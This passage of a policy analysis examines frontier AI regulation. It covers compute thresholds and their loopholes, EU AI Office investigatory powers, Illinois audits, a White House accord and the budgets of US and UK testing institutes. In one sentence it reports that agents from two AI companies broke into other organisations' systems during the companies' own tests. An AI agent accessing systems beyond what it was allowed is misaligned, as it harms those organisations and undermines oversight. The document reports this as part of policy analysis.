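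*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), archived in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. For each new model, they must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The wording would apparently allow a developer to comply by reporting that nobody outside had tested the model.

The definition of deployment helps outsiders. A developer has to publish its report when it deploys a model, but giving a third party the model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a company can share an unreleased model with testers without having to publish the report. The text from the New York State Senate has the same exception, and the Illinois bill extends it to research. None of the three definitions requires a developer to give outsiders access.

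### Where training compute misleads

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed American threshold would then no longer apply to new models with abilities that lawmakers had meant to cover.

Users can also buy ability after training. In AISI's tests, models given 50 million tokens could complete much longer hacking tasks than they could with a smaller budget. A threshold based on training compute doesn't register this at all. For a model with 100 billion parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes at most

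2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or a millionth of the European threshold. An attacker could make many such attempts with a model that no regulator had looked at. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats this use of inference as one of several ways round a threshold and recommends changes to the law, though it cautions that the exchange rate between training and inference compute varies with the task.

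Newer models don't always take more training compute than older ones either. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about five months earlier. Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5's hardware imply that it took roughly 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed here. If the low end is right and GPT-5 took half as much, GPT-4.5 would count as a frontier model in California but GPT-5 would not. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer because it had trained GPT-4.5, but the duty to publish a report applies to each new frontier model, so OpenAI could have released GPT-5 without one. A law that put its duties on the developer and covered every model the developer released would close this gap.

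All three objections concern dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A threshold can also cover harmless models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to use 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and some of their models will be well behind the frontier.

### A filter, and a model just below it

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that it should never settle a high-stakes decision, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Compute should instead serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which should then rely on tests of the models' abilities. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when they can't yet know what the model will be able to do.

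The reply is easiest to judge with a model that the filter just misses, such as one that again has 100 billion parameters but is trained on 16 trillion tokens of text. Training it takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4 per cent below the European threshold. Another 0.7 trillion tokens would put it over, and so would a modest amount of extra reinforcement learning.

Such a model would be about as capable as one just above the threshold. Its provider would have to document it, but wouldn't have to look for dangerous abilities or report incidents. The Commission can still designate it as carrying systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and a scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab 48, can alert the Commission. A provider whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it doesn't carry systemic risk.

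The weakness is that somebody has to notice the model first. Its developer has no duty to run the tests that would reveal a problem, so the evidence would probably have to come from outsiders. If the model is sold to the public, outsiders can gather some of that evidence for a few thousand dollars in tokens. They would find it much harder to show that a developer had understated its compute by 4 per cent, because their own estimates can be several times too high or too low.

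The filter argument is therefore fairly convincing for the EU but weaker for California, where SB 53 has no such second route. A developer whose model took 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations is only "encouraged" to report incidents. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers' models may need further legislation.

From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well and the third tolerably. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses alternatives, including direct tests of ability and *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of operations for better training methods. Both would track the risk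 more closely, but a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, and outsiders can't adjust for methods that a developer keeps secret. California could also lower the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains, but the law would then cover more models that are harmless.

### What the European Commission can demand

Until August 2026 the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a hacking model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but had not obtained access. In Europe, only AISI had been able to test Mythos directly.

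The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can be done through an API or with deeper access that may include source code. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

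The Office first used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered safety, security, independent outside testing and how providers monitor models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 says those companies' answers were about safety measures, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right.

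The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, about safety after the two companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office found the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents were running in the companies' own tests, while the Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the EU market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48.

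If she is wrong, the Commission's powers would start only once a model goes on sale, too late to prevent incidents like these.

So far the Office appears to have used only its power to ask for documents. Testing a model also requires a secure environment, especially if the developer hands over a version without safeguards. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. In May, the Commission's spokesperson gave no specifics when reporters asked how it would stop a model from falling into the wrong hands.

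### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois instead makes the developer hire an inspector for a yearly audit. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators included audits in an earlier bill, but the governor vetoed it, and they left audits out of SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits could return under the next governor.

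The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can forbid note-taking. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture might have trouble meeting that condition because of its business ties to Anthropic, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest".

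The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. In that version of the bill, the attorney general also receives a redacted copy, so the state sees less than the auditor.

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, mainly by writing a safety framework and following it. An auditor could do this without testing the model, so a shortage of chips would hardly affect the audit. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer will pass if it promises to run a weak test and does so. The auditor would have to describe the method used and assess the company's internal controls, so a reader might still notice that the test was weak.

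Congress might override the audit before it starts. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure.

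That plan changed on 19 November, when Trahan proposed that federal law override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Her version will have a better chance when Democrats take control of the House in January. If it passed, someone would still have to decide whether a yearly audit in Illinois is stricter than whatever Congress requires.

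### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions resemble those of the Illinois law, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

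A company that skips its audit in Illinois risks a fine of up to $1 million. That is a small threat to OpenAI, which planned to spend that much on compute every ten minutes in 2026. But a lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, and a court could establish what the company had failed to do, whereas under the accord the public would have to rely on companies to admit their own failures.

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House completed in August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House has not published the text. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the tests are long enough or who sees the results.

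### Who pays for the public testers

The American centre that would do much of this testing is very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News. Formerly CAISI, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Ten million dollars would still pay for about 1,870 runs of AISI's full hacking suite at the average price, or 31 runs of the eightfold version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It would cover little of the most demanding work, since the 3 million attempts needed to catch a one-in-a-million fault would cost more than half of it.

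Salaries are a tighter limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, 40 people would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for tests. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs can easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill before the House would double the budget to $20 million, and that Obernolte, its sponsor, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

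CAISI does get access to models. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. Its staff can also test in classified settings, which few private evaluators could offer.

Whether the centre's test results are published or acted on is a political decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, and that its tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to suspend Mythos and Fable. In April the White House had removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and by November the staff were reporting informally to the White House. A larger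 budget would let the centre run more tests, but it wouldn't make the results public.

Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year, more than eight times CAISI's at recent exchange rates. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six and reports that AISI has more than three times the staff. The difference shows in published reports. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has no power to compel anyone, so it too depends on developers' consent. Developers may agree partly because AISI's staff find flaws that the companies want to fix.

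In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of the institute's current budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. A separate biosecurity programme is to receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). If that programme has to judge how dangerous the two companies' models are, it will have the same conflict of interest as a university group that depends on free credits.

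The EU's AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks, but it is unclear how much money it has for testing. It can stretch its budget by appointing outside experts, though many qualified people already test models for developers or AISI.

From January 2027, New York will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure and pay a share of the oversight office's costs, according to PolicyRisk. A company that dislikes a finding can't withdraw this money, as it could with donated credits. If Congress gave CAISSI the $100 million that Obernolte suggested and split the cost equally among the five largest developers, each would pay $20 million a year.
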